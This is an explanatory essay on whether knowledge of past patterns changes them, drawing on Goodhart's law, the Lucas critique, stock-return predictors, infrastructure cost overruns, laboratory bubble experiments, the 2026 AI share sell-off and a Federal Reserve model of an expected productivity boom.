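In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about Britain's attempts to control its money supply. Economists had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, but it broke down soon after officials began to rely on it. Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

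The data used to compare AI with earlier technologies can therefore mislead a forecaster. Nobody set a target for electricity's share of factory power in 1919, so that share was a fair guide to how far factories had changed. China now has official targets for AI adoption, and local officials can help to meet them by counting any device with a chatbot in it. AI could then appear to be spreading much faster than electricity did, even if firms were reorganising no faster. A forecaster who used the old relationship between adoption and productivity would expect productivity gains too early.

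The investor George Soros described another idea, reflexivity, in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Investors try to understand the facts about a company, but their beliefs also change those facts. His examples include the conglomerates of the 1960s, which investors valued highly because their earnings per share were growing fast. The high share prices let the conglomerates buy other companies cheaply with their own shares, which raised earnings per share and seemed to prove the investors right. This continued until the conglomerates could no longer find large enough companies to buy, and then the process reversed.

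Reflexivity describes change over time, which the 1954 theorem leaves out. Belief and reality can reinforce each other and move far from any consistent forecast before they turn back. If investors expect AI to repeat the success of electricity, AI companies can raise money cheaply and build more data centres, and the construction then looks like evidence that the investors were right. But Soros's account doesn't specify how strong the feedback is or when it will reverse, so almost any boom and bust fits it afterwards. Others have been more precise about particular cases. For example, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago modelled a boom that people expect in advance.

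The last idea is the Lucas critique, which the Chicago economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Governments at the time used equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. In the data of the 1950s and 1960s, for example, higher inflation went with lower unemployment, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relationship depended on what workers and firms expected. Once they expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

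Lucas concluded that economists could not use such equations to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. He wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints, then work out how they would behave under the new policy. He was writing about government policy, but his argument also applies to changes in what people know, which also change what they expect.

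To apply the critique to the productivity lag, we have to separate the causes that depend on beliefs from those that don't. For electricity, knowing the history could have corrected the factory owners' failure of imagination, but power would have been just as expensive and their old buildings just as sound. Lucas's argument shows that a pattern can shift when people learn about it, but economists have had to test case by case how much it shifts.

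## How much does a pattern change once people know about it?

To measure how much knowledge changes a pattern, researchers need the date people learned of it and data from before and after. Stock returns come closest to providing all of this. Construction budgets also have long records, and governments changed the rules at known dates. Economists have also tested Lucas's argument directly by checking whether economic relationships shifted when policy did.

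### Stock returns before and after publication

Finance researchers look for characteristics of companies that predict how their shares will perform. For example, shares that are cheap relative to the company's sales have tended to do better afterwards than expensive ones. An investor can use such a predictor by buying the shares that rank highest on it and selling short those that rank lowest (borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later). The profit is the difference in return between the two groups.

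How well a predictor works after publication should depend on why it worked before. If other investors were making a mistake, readers can trade against it, which moves prices until most of the profit is gone. If the profit was a reward for taking risk, it should continue, because the risk is still there. If the researcher found the pattern by luck, it should disappear in new data whether or not anyone reads the paper.

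Individual predictors of stock returns have changed in different ways after becoming known. Shares that had recently risen outperformed by even more after a well-known 1993 paper on this "momentum" effect. But funds that bought shares based on small company size or a low price relative to assets stopped beating the market once those predictors became known. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, therefore followed 97 predictors from 80 studies. They compared profits during the years the original researchers had studied, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

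In the original data, an investor who bought $100 of the favoured shares and sold short $100 of the others made an average of 58.2 cents a month. Between the end of that data and publication, the average profit was about 43 cents a month, 26 percent lower. After publication it was about 24.5 cents, 58 percent below the original figure.

McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication to separate luck from learning. Researchers try many predictors and publish those that look best, and some of these look good partly by chance. The profit due to chance disappears as soon as new data come in, when few investors have heard of the predictor. McLean and Pontiff therefore use the 26 percent fall in the gap to estimate the effect of luck. Luck should lower profits by the same amount after publication, so they attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the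 post-publication fall to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it. They consider 32 points a minimum because some investors probably saw early drafts, so learning may also explain part of the fall in the gap.

Cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds could also have reduced profits in the later years, which this reasoning ignores. McLean and Pontiff checked for this by comparing each predictor with the average of all the predictors in the same month, which removes any change that affected them all equally. By this measure, profits fell by 31 percent in the gap and 53 percent after publication, so the difference, the part due to publication, shrinks from 32 percentage points to about 22.

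Other evidence suggests investors did act on the research. After publication, trading increased in the shares a predictor picked out, and short sellers concentrated more on the ones it ranked lowest. The response took time. For two years after publication, profits stayed near their level in the gap before publication, and they fell further in the third year, although estimates for single years are imprecise.

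Profits after publication held up best where trading on a predictor was expensive or risky. They were higher for predictors that relied on small companies, rarely traded shares, and shares with company-specific price swings, which are hard to insure against. Profits fell least for predictors that compare a share's price with the company's sales or assets. They fell most for predictors calculated only from market data, such as prices and trading volume, though the difference between these and the others could be chance.

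### Did publication cause the fall?

In *Anomalies Across the Globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found that profits reliably fell after publication only in the United States. Investors in other countries could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept them from acting on the research. If so, knowledge of a pattern had little effect on prices where trading on it was expensive.

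Other researchers doubt that publication mattered much even in the United States. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) calculated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which should work. They matched each of about 200 published predictors with ratios that would have passed a standard statistical test in the same years. After those years, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original profit on average, and the matched ratios kept 51 percent. If investors reading the papers had caused most of the fall, the matched ratios, which came from no paper, should have kept more of their profit.

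The ratios are not a perfect comparison group, however. Many of the best ones matched ideas that were also in the journals, such as avoiding companies that invest heavily or issue many new shares. Investors who traded on the published version would have reduced the profit from similar ratios too. The ratios that worked best in 1963–80 were no less profitable on average between 1981 and 2004, but their profit then fell to 40 percent of its original level. That drop came as the internet was making company data easy to get, but most of the papers on the same ideas had also appeared by then, so the timing does not show whether publication caused it.

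Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tried to predict which of 72 published strategies would fade most. On average, return relative to risk fell by 43 percent after publication. Strategies with complicated formulas, or whose past success depended on a few shares, faded more, which suggests that their original results were partly luck. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added almost nothing to the prediction. The best single predictor was the year of publication, with newer strategies fading more. Later researchers may have searched harder for lucky results, and later investors may also have copied good strategies faster.

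Learning from publications therefore probably removed between very little and a third of the original profit in the United States. McLean and Pontiff argue for a higher figure because some investors learned early, but their argument is weaker than the evidence from the computer's ratios that profits would have fallen anyway. On any of these estimates, a large part of the pattern survived publication.

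### Construction budgets without a rule

Public construction shows how little can change when the people who know about a pattern benefit from it. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in cost estimates over 70 years, and none in traffic forecasts over 30. *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects* (Lundberg, Jenpanitsub and Pyddoke, 2011) covers 167 road and rail projects completed between 1997 and 2009. Overruns seemed to decline after 2005, but that was when the road and rail agencies began adjusting for inflation with price indexes they had constructed themselves. Lundberg and colleagues corrected for this and found that overruns had stayed about the same.

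One explanation for railway cost overruns is the incentives of the people involved. A town that wants the national government to pay for a railway gains from a low estimate, because a cheap project is more likely to win approval and national taxpayers pay most of any later increase. The agency that builds the line gets praise for high quality and criticism for overspending, so how hard it tries to save money depends on which of these its superiors care about more. Even if everyone knows that railways usually cost more than promised, a town would still lose by submitting an honest estimate when its competitors do not.

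A 2002 review for the British Treasury provides some evidence for this account. Among 50 large public projects, those that the government bought in the usual way cost an average of 47 percent more than estimated, while those where private investors put up the money and carried more of the risk cost 1 percent more. Both groups could draw on the same British experience. However, only 11 of the projects were privately financed, and they may have been easier to build or more thoroughly planned.

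### What happened when uplifts became official

In 2003 Britain became the first country to require uplifts for large public projects, whatever planners thought of their own estimates. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that the European Union, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands later introduced the method.

Park compared the 50 projects from the Treasury's review with 39 British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. The average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. The government had set budgets meant to give projects an even chance of meeting them, and 62 percent did. Of 68 American transport projects planned without the method, only 53 percent stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient 70 percent of the time.

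Much of the British improvement could come simply from adding an allowance to the budget. A project with an estimate of $100 million and a final cost of $138 million has a 38 percent overrun. If officials add a 31 percent allowance to the estimate and the builders still spend $138 million, the forecast is much more accurate and the overrun falls to 5 percent. Park measured costs against budgets that included the allowance, so the results do not show whether Britain built anything more cheaply.

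The earlier British group covered large public purchases in general, while 35 of the 39 later British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. Park could not build a better comparison because the government had discarded the older records. The data also leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. American projects overran by only 7.7 percent on average without official uplifts, though their budgets included larger allowances for risk. The British figure in this sample would probably have been well below 38 percent even without the new rule.

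In *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed a 23.6-billion-kroner Danish rail project that failed to meet its objectives even though planners had used reference-class forecasting. Themsen argues that the method cannot remove bias because many people and tools influence every estimate. For example, the planners who choose the reference class may also want the project to go ahead.

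One failure is weak evidence against a method that predicts a range of outcomes. If the uplift is set at the median of past overruns, half of all projects should still exceed their budgets. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) add in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that extreme overruns are more common than a bell curve would suggest. They were answering two critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, before Themsen's article appeared, but the point also applies to the Danish case.

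Flyvbjerg and colleagues disagreed with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui mainly about which budget to measure overruns from. The critics preferred the budget when the government signs a construction contract, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the time of the decision to build, because they want to know whether the decision-makers had accurate information. They also argue that their data probably understate overruns, since well-managed projects are more likely to keep good records. This is a good defence of their figures on past overruns, but it does not show that uplifts reduce project costs.

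Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether reference-class forecasting could work where people understate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes the method's first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought then that it had little potential where politics was the main cause of bad estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it could still help if an independent agency checked the numbers, because the forecast comes from past results rather than the promoter's opinion. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman. They do on the accuracy of budgets, but only because the Treasury could impose the rule on people who would not have chosen it.

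### How an uplift becomes spending

Once an uplift is in a project's budget, managers may approve a more expensive design or bargain less hard with contractors because they know the money is available.

Suppose the rail line estimated at $1 billion would cost $1.447 billion if its official budget stayed at $1 billion. The ministry adds the 44.7 percent uplift, raising the budget to $1.447 billion. If managers spend an extra 20 cents for every dollar added to the budget, the line will cost about $1.536 billion, still 6 percent over budget. A budget of about $1.559 billion would match the final cost after managers react, but the railway would then cost $112 million more than it would have without an uplift.

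Promoters can react as well. A town that expects the 44.7 percent uplift and wants a final budget of $1 billion can submit an estimate of $691 million. If the line then costs $1.447 billion, the overrun on the submitted estimate is 109 percent. A ministry that recalculated its uplift from projects like this would have to more than double it, which would give towns a reason to cut their estimates again. The UK government has since recalculated its own uplifts in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, but nothing in it establishes that promoters have behaved this way.

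A government can limit the first problem by using one number to decide whether to build and another to control spending. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes the British uplifts as figures for economic appraisal, the stage at which officials compare a project's costs with its benefits. Officials could use the higher cost in the appraisal and give managers a smaller budget, while the ministry holds the rest in reserve. But Lundberg and colleagues warn that builders may lower quality to stay within a tight budget, and that correcting the defects later can cost more than was saved.

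### Testing the Lucas critique

To test the Lucas critique, economists find a time when a government clearly changed how it set policy, then check whether an equation that described the economy before the change still describes it afterwards.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no evidence of the effect he described. They also tested an equation for how much money people in Britain hold, and it remained stable when policy changed. This seems to conflict with Goodhart's account of British money relationships breaking down in the 1970s, but both could be right if he was using a simpler equation that left out an important variable.

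Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Stanley combined the results of many tests in *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) and found that support for Lucas vanished after discounting studies with questionable models. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues describe how economists who used the older equations defended them in the 1970s and 1980s. These economists argued that the critique had little practical importance and supported this with statistical work on their own models.

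People may respond to a change even when tests find no shift in the data. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people looked ahead and adjusted to policy, as Lucas had argued. The simulated central bank changed how it set interest rates by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had in recent decades. Rudebusch then fitted the kind of simple equation that Lucas had criticised to the simulated data, and it remained fairly stable. The shift can be too small to notice if the policy change is small or if expectations only weakly affect behaviour.

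Rudebusch mentions a study by Jesper Lindé that found large shifts using a different simulated economy, which Rudebusch considered less realistic. Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, found that the usual tests are flawed because they assume the economy's random fluctuations stay the same size. A change in policy can also change the size of those fluctuations, and the tests are then likely to miss a shift in the relationship itself. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found evidence for the Lucas critique in American data.

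Measured relationships seldom shifted enough for standard tests to detect, though some of those tests would have missed real changes. The productivity lag is much harder to test because there are only three lags to compare, those of steam, electricity and computers. Economists can overlook a shift in decades of quarterly data, so nobody could detect one from three lags, even if managers' knowledge of electricity had shortened the computer lag by several years.

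### When knowledge changes a pattern

Four conditions help explain why the results differ: who gains from acting on the knowledge, whether one person or organisation can act alone, how quickly the outcome becomes clear, and whether the pattern came from ignorance or incentives.

| Field | Who gains by acting | Can one actor act alone? | Speed of feedback | Main source of the pattern | Change once people knew |
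|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American stock predictors | The trader | Yes | Months to a few years | Other investors' mistakes, risk and luck | Profits fell 58%, with up to about 32 points due to publication |
| Construction estimates without a rule | Taxpayers; promoters often lose | No, an honest promoter may lose to rivals | Years | Incentives and optimism | No improvement over 70 years |
| Construction estimates with official uplifts | The treasury | Yes, if it controls approval | Years | Incentives and optimism | Average overrun of 5%, against 38% in an earlier, different group |
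| Responses to economic policy | Workers and firms | Partly, within existing contracts | Months to years | Expectations, habits and contracts | Usually too small to detect |
| Firms adopting AI | The firm, though some managers and staff may lose | Within its own operations | Often years | Costs, missing skills, ignorance and incentives | Not yet measured |

American stock trading is close to the best case for knowledge of a pattern to change it. A fund that believes a paper can trade on it the same week, without anyone's permission, and keep the profit. A few large funds can also move a price for everyone, including investors who have never heard of the research. By contrast, a firm that reorganises its work around AI raises only its own output per hour. Output per hour across the economy rises much less until many other firms do the same or lose customers to it.

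McLean and Pontiff measured a fall in profit, which has no fixed relationship to the number of years that firms need to retrain people and replace equipment, so a forecaster should not use their result to take 32 percent off the productivity lag. The figure isn't a strict upper limit either, because knowledge could spread and build in technology adoption in a way that it can't in a stock market. Traders who use a predictor leave less profit for later traders, while firms that work out how to use AI may make it easier for others, as their staff change jobs and consultants sell what they have learned.

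The finding from foreign stock markets applies better here. Investors outside the United States could read the research, but profits there didn't reliably fall, probably because trading on it was harder. Similarly, knowing about the dynamo won't give a manufacturer the engineers or money it needs to reorganise. That knowledge should shorten the lag most where firms have the means to change but have misjudged what to do.

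Some of that misjudgement had disappeared before today's AI arrived, because managers had already heard during the re-engineering craze of the 1990s that they should redesign their work. They now more likely lack detailed knowledge of how to reorganise a particular hospital or insurance office, and they can't learn that from the history of electric motors.

Construction is the better guide where incentives cause the delay. A department head whose staff and budget would shrink after a reorganisation has a reason to move slowly, however well informed the chief executive is. A company selling AI systems has much the same reason to promise quick results as a railway promoter. Someone with authority over these people can overrule them, as the Treasury overruled planners, but no one has that kind of authority over an entire economy.

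Knowing about a pattern may improve a chief executive's forecast without changing the outcome. A company that studies past projects could learn that retraining usually takes three years, and plan for three years instead of one. Its budget would be more accurate, but the retraining would take just as long. It could even take longer if managers given three years feel no need to finish in two.

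## Does knowing about past booms restrain the next one?

If knowledge of past booms restrains anyone, it should restrain investors, because an investor who remembers the last crash can sell immediately, while a firm needs time to retrain its staff even if its managers know the history. This is hard to test with real share prices because nobody knows what a share is worth until years later. Economists have therefore set up small laboratory markets in which they decide what a share is worth and tell the traders.

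### Bubbles in shares of known value

Most of these experiments follow a design that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, describe the design and review 72 markets that used it or a variation on it.

Each trader starts with some cash and some shares, and can trade with the others in 15 periods under rules like those of a stock exchange. In every period each share pays a random dividend that averages 24 cents. Shares pay nothing else, so a share in period *t* is worth the dividends still to come:

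value = $0.24 × (16 − *t*)

A share is worth $3.60 in the first period and 24 cents in the last. The experimenters announce the value before every period, and the traders keep the money they make.

First-time traders typically pushed prices to two or three times the announced value and kept them too high for ten or eleven periods, until the market crashed near the end. Porter and Smith measure a bubble by subtracting the lowest gap between price and true value from the highest, then dividing by the starting value of $3.60. In 19 markets of first-time traders, the average was 1.21, a swing of about $4.36. The average was 0.75 when a group came back for a second session and 0.10, or 36 cents, in a third session, which only three markets reached.

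Business experience outside the laboratory made no difference. On their first attempt, company managers, small-business owners and professional share dealers produced the same bubbles as students, and one of the worst came from a group of business people in Tucson, Arizona.

Making the dividend certain didn't prevent bubbles either. Porter and Smith conclude that traders were unsure what the others would do. Someone who knows that a share is worth $2 may still pay $4 for it if they think another trader will soon pay $5. Once a group has been through two crashes together, its members expect each other to sell, so nobody wants to pay $4.

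Many other findings in this field have failed when researchers repeated the experiments. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 claims from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant replicated, and the new effects averaged 2.9 percent of the original size. Claims about emotions, self-control and gender all failed, but experience did reduce bubbles. The *Thar She Blows* entry in FORRT's public register of replications quotes the team's finding that mispricing fell substantially when the market ran a second time.

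### What brings bubbles back

In all these experiments, traders returned to an unchanged market. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) let groups trade until prices settled near the true value, then gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain. A bubble formed again among these experienced traders. Other groups traded under these conditions from the start, and a few still produced bubbles in their third session. Kimbrough and Jaworski (2014) made dividends depend on the profits of a simulated firm, which another participant ran in some markets. Experience shrank bubbles less than in earlier experiments, partly because traders had to guess what that participant would do.

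New traders are another possible cause of recurring bubbles. *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2003) had groups of six trade for three rounds, then replaced two or four traders in each group with beginners. Bubbles mostly did not return, even with four beginners. When the researchers described the design at a conference, nearly all of the thirty or so economists who guessed the result expected bubbles to return. The experienced traders opened every market and earned about $2 more each than the beginners.

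A later study with the same short title, *Bubbles and Experience*, brought in beginners steadily rather than once at the end, so that they made up one-third or two-thirds of the traders. By the third market, bubbles had not shrunk significantly. The results may differ because Dufwenberg and colleagues' groups had three rounds to settle before any beginners joined. Real stock markets never go that long without newcomers, so the later experiment is the better guide to them.

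The most serious challenge comes from *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018). In one of its two experiments, groups of six traded a share. Each period, the share paid a dividend of 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and cash earned 4 percent interest. The average dividend is 5 points, so the share is always worth 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125 points. Traders knew that a round would last between 25 and 40 periods, but not exactly how many. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 125 points.

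Even in groups that learned the true value, 125, before they started, the price averaged 583 in the first round, 540 in the second and 500 in the third. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber counted a bubble whenever a round's average price was at least double the true value. All nine of these groups had a bubble in the first round, and six still had one in the third. In the other experiment, where participants only forecast prices and a computer traded for them, all nine fully informed groups had a bubble in the third round. In both experiments, bubbles started earlier in later rounds.

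Kopányi-Peuker and Weber think the longer, uncertain duration of their markets probably explains why their results differ from earlier ones, and point out that real shares have no fixed end date either. But their traders also had far more cash relative to the value of their shares. Each group started with 33,000 points in cash and 18 shares worth 2,250 points in total, a ratio of almost 15 to 1. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' markets, the cash and the shares were worth the same. Hussam and colleagues brought a bubble back partly by adding cash, so the extra cash may explain some of the high prices.

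### Reading about bubbles instead of living through them

Most people who know about the railway mania or the dot-com crash have only read about it. Porter and Smith describe a direct test of how much reading helps. Three graduate students studied the 1988 paper before joining a market with six or nine ordinary traders. They also saw a running count of bids and offers, which helps predict the next price change, and were allowed to sell short.

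When the other traders were beginners, the students had reached the selling limit by period 11, and the others kept buying. The bubble was about half the usual size, at 0.63, but lasted 13 periods instead of nine. The students also had to buy back the shares they had sold short, which kept the price from falling to its true value at the end. When the other traders had already been through one bubble, the bubble's size was only 0.25. So the students' knowledge helped mainly when the other traders had learned from experience. The experiment covered only five markets and can't separate the effect of reading from the effects of the bid counts and short selling.

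Teaching everyone about earlier bubbles seems to have no effect on new ones. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Identifying and Popping Bubbles* (2009) lists it among the measures that failed in the laboratory. A warning about the current price works better. When Corgnet, Kujal and Porter sent inexperienced traders the public message "The price is too high", bubbles were smaller and shorter. Everyone receives the message at once, so each trader has some reason to think the others will stop buying. Traders can learn from a history lesson that bubbles burst, but not that they are in one or that the others have noticed.

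In another experiment, participants who watched a replay of an earlier market and were paid what one of its traders had earned produced smaller bubbles in their own first market, though trading seemed to teach them more than watching did.

According to the *Marginal Revolution* post, Smith was asked whether the three bubbles that traders need in the laboratory might correspond to three large ones in real life, such as those in dot-com shares, commodities and housing, and he thought this was a reasonable inference. Porter and Smith also cite Edward Renshaw's study of the American stock market, which found that crashes were larger the longer it had been since the last one. A long gap gives investors time to forget, but it also gives prices time to rise, so the pattern would probably appear even if nobody forgot anything.

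By Smith's count, anyone who had invested through all three was fully trained by 2009. But a fund manager who is 45 in 2026 was 19 when dot-com shares crashed, and many people buying AI shares are younger.

### What AI investors said about earlier booms

The leaders of the AI boom discussed the precedents publicly while they were spending. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and compared the mood to the dot-com boom, when people had also become overexcited about something real. In October Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called AI an industrial bubble. He thought society would benefit even if investors lost money, as it had from the drugs that came out of the biotechnology boom of the 1990s.

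Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed the history in the most detail. On a podcast in September 2025, he said that builders of railways and fibre-optic networks had taken on too much debt and that many had failed when the economy weakened. He thought the same could happen with AI, but he considered building too slowly a greater risk for Meta than misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. Although he had blamed debt for the earlier failures, Meta arranged about $27 billion of outside finance the following month for a data centre in Louisiana, through a joint venture that kept most of the debt off its own books. Meta had large profits, however, and could afford more debt than a railway promoter could.

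Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, has been compared to Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy their products, and lost heavily when the customers went bankrupt. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts in November 2025. But Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres. Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. It made that promise a year after the memo, while its shares were falling, and the fall is a more likely reason for the promise than Lucent's history.

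The AI boom began with safer finance than the telecom boom. The largest cloud companies paid for their first AI data centres mainly out of profits, and supporters of the boom often gave this as the reason it was different from 2000. But nobody has shown that the companies chose to use profits because of the dot-com crash, and using cash they already had was the obvious choice. The safer finance also didn't last. Croucher cites a November 2026 European Central Bank review, which found that most of these companies were spending more in 2026 than their operations brought in. They increasingly borrowed the rest and kept some of the debt off their balance sheets.

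The central bank cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. It warns that a boom built on debt could end in losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Telecom companies are again the precedent. Many had gone bankrupt by the time demand caught up with the networks they had built.

### The share falls of late 2026

AI shares began to slide in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 index of large companies fell 4.4 percent on 5 November, after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. The technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent high.

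NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 10 percent in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020. Anthropic went public that week, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day, then fell almost to the offer price on the second. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but investors kept selling. US stock futures rebounded sharply the following Monday. Croucher points out that a lasting fall and a brief panic look the same while they are happening.

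In the *Wall Street Journal* column *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, Mackintosh (2026) compares how far seven technology companies had fallen from their highs by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
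| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost the same. If knowing about the dot-com crash had kept investors from overpaying, AI shares should have fallen less. However, the comparison understates the losses in 2000 because the list includes seven companies that survived and none that went bankrupt. The whole S&P 500 had fallen by almost 15 percent in 2000 and by 12 percent in 2026. The dot-com crash led to a recession and another wave of selling in 2001, and Mackintosh says it is too early to know whether that will happen again.

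Analysts have drawn opposite advice from the same history. *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, describes a note in which Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard warned clients against taking comfort from strong demand and rising profits. He wrote that investors had been just as hopeful early in the dot-com crash. Dan Ives, a technology analyst quoted by Croucher, thinks selling now is a mistake because he expects AI to start a fourth industrial revolution soon. Both could cite Amazon, which lost more than 90 percent of its value in the 2000 dot-com crash and later became one of the largest companies in the world.

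Recent recoveries may have encouraged investors more than their knowledge of past booms deterred them. AI shares had fallen several times since 2023 and quickly recovered, so people who bought after each drop made money. Hank Smith, an investment strategist, told NPR that investors had needed two or three weeks to realise that this drop was not like the others. Railway investors in the 1840s had a similar problem, since the boom they remembered best had ended well for those who kept their shares.

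None of the reasons NPR gives for the fall involves investors remembering an earlier crash. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress and promised tougher rules. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal, though the board soon reinstated him. Croucher argues that higher interest rates could give the industry the discipline it needs. This would fit the laboratory results, in which traders who had more cash or could buy on credit produced larger bubbles.

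### Warsh and Goolsbee on the 1990s

Knowledge of past booms can also affect the rest of the economy by changing what people spend before the benefits arrive. This possibility is central to a dispute inside the Federal Reserve, in which both sides cite the 1990s.

In the mid-1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, saw strong profits, rising wages and falling unemployment together with falling inflation. He inferred that productivity must be growing faster than the statistics showed, and argued against raising interest rates. Later data proved him right. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026, has held up Greenspan's judgement as a model for the AI era. Before taking the job, Warsh called AI a potentially powerful force for lower inflation (Schmedders 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If firms can produce more with the same workers, the economy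 can grow without pushing up prices, and the central bank can cut rates.

The difficulty is timing. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls the argument a bet on the long run, made while AI is adding to inflation. Companies building data centres compete with everyone else for electricity, equipment and workers now, but most of the extra output comes later. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for faster price rises and have signalled support for raising rates again. In the 16 November speech Rugaber covers, Warsh said nothing about inflation but spent more time than before on the risks, including a fall in share prices if AI investments pay less than people expect.

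Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, responded to the argument based on the 1990s at a conference in May. He said that the right interest rate depends on whether people see the productivity boom coming. In the mid-1990s they didn't, so Greenspan was right to hold off raising rates. By the end of the decade everyone was talking about a new economy, and people were spending income they expected but hadn't yet earned. The Federal Reserve raised its rate six times in less than twelve months in 1999 and 2000. Goolsbee thinks the right policy now depends on which half of the 1990s the present resembles.

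### The Chicago Fed's model

*The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (September 2026), by economists at Goolsbee's Chicago Fed, sets out the reasoning. Its model economy has households, firms and a central bank. Households work for the firms and buy what they produce, and output equals labour multiplied by its productivity. Wages and prices adjust slowly. There are no machines or buildings, so households can't save by investing in them, and one household can borrow only if another lends.

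The central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule, a formula named after the economist John Taylor:

policy rate = natural rate + *a* × (inflation − target) + *b* × (output − potential output)

The natural rate is the interest rate at which people would want to spend exactly what the economy can produce if wages and prices could adjust at once. Potential output is what the economy can produce without inflation moving away from the target. The numbers *a* and *b* set how strongly the bank responds.

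Now suppose productivity grows by one extra percentage point a year for ten years. In the first simulation, people expect each quarter that growth will return to normal in the next one, so they have no reason to spend more in advance, and the natural rate doesn't change. Wages lag behind productivity, which lowers firms' costs, and inflation falls. Output rises above potential, which on its own would lead the bank to raise its rate under the rule, but the fall in inflation outweighs this, and the bank sets its rate about 0.75 percentage points lower for as long as the surge lasts.

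In the second simulation, everyone knows from the start that the ten years of faster growth are coming. By the end, output per hour will be about 10 percent higher than it would have been otherwise. Households want to spend some of that future income now, but firms can't yet produce the extra goods. Households will wait only if the interest rate is higher, so the natural rate rises. Inflation and output change about as much as in the first simulation, but the bank sets its rate about 0.5 points higher.

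| | Each year's growth is a surprise | Everyone expects all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Falls | Falls about as much |
| Output | Above potential | Above potential by about as much |
| Natural rate | Unchanged | Rises by roughly 1.25 points |
| Policy rate | About 0.75 points lower | About 0.5 points higher |

If inflation and output behave alike in both cases, the 1.25-point difference between −0.75 and +0.5 must come entirely from the natural rate.

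The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for cases in between. If the effects combine in proportion and people expect a share *s* of the extra growth, the policy rate changes by −0.75 + 1.25*s*. This is zero at *s* = 0.6, so a central banker who thinks the public expects less than about 60 percent of the extra growth should cut rates, and one who thinks it expects more should raise them. Nobody can measure that share precisely, so two officials who accept the same model could still vote in opposite directions.

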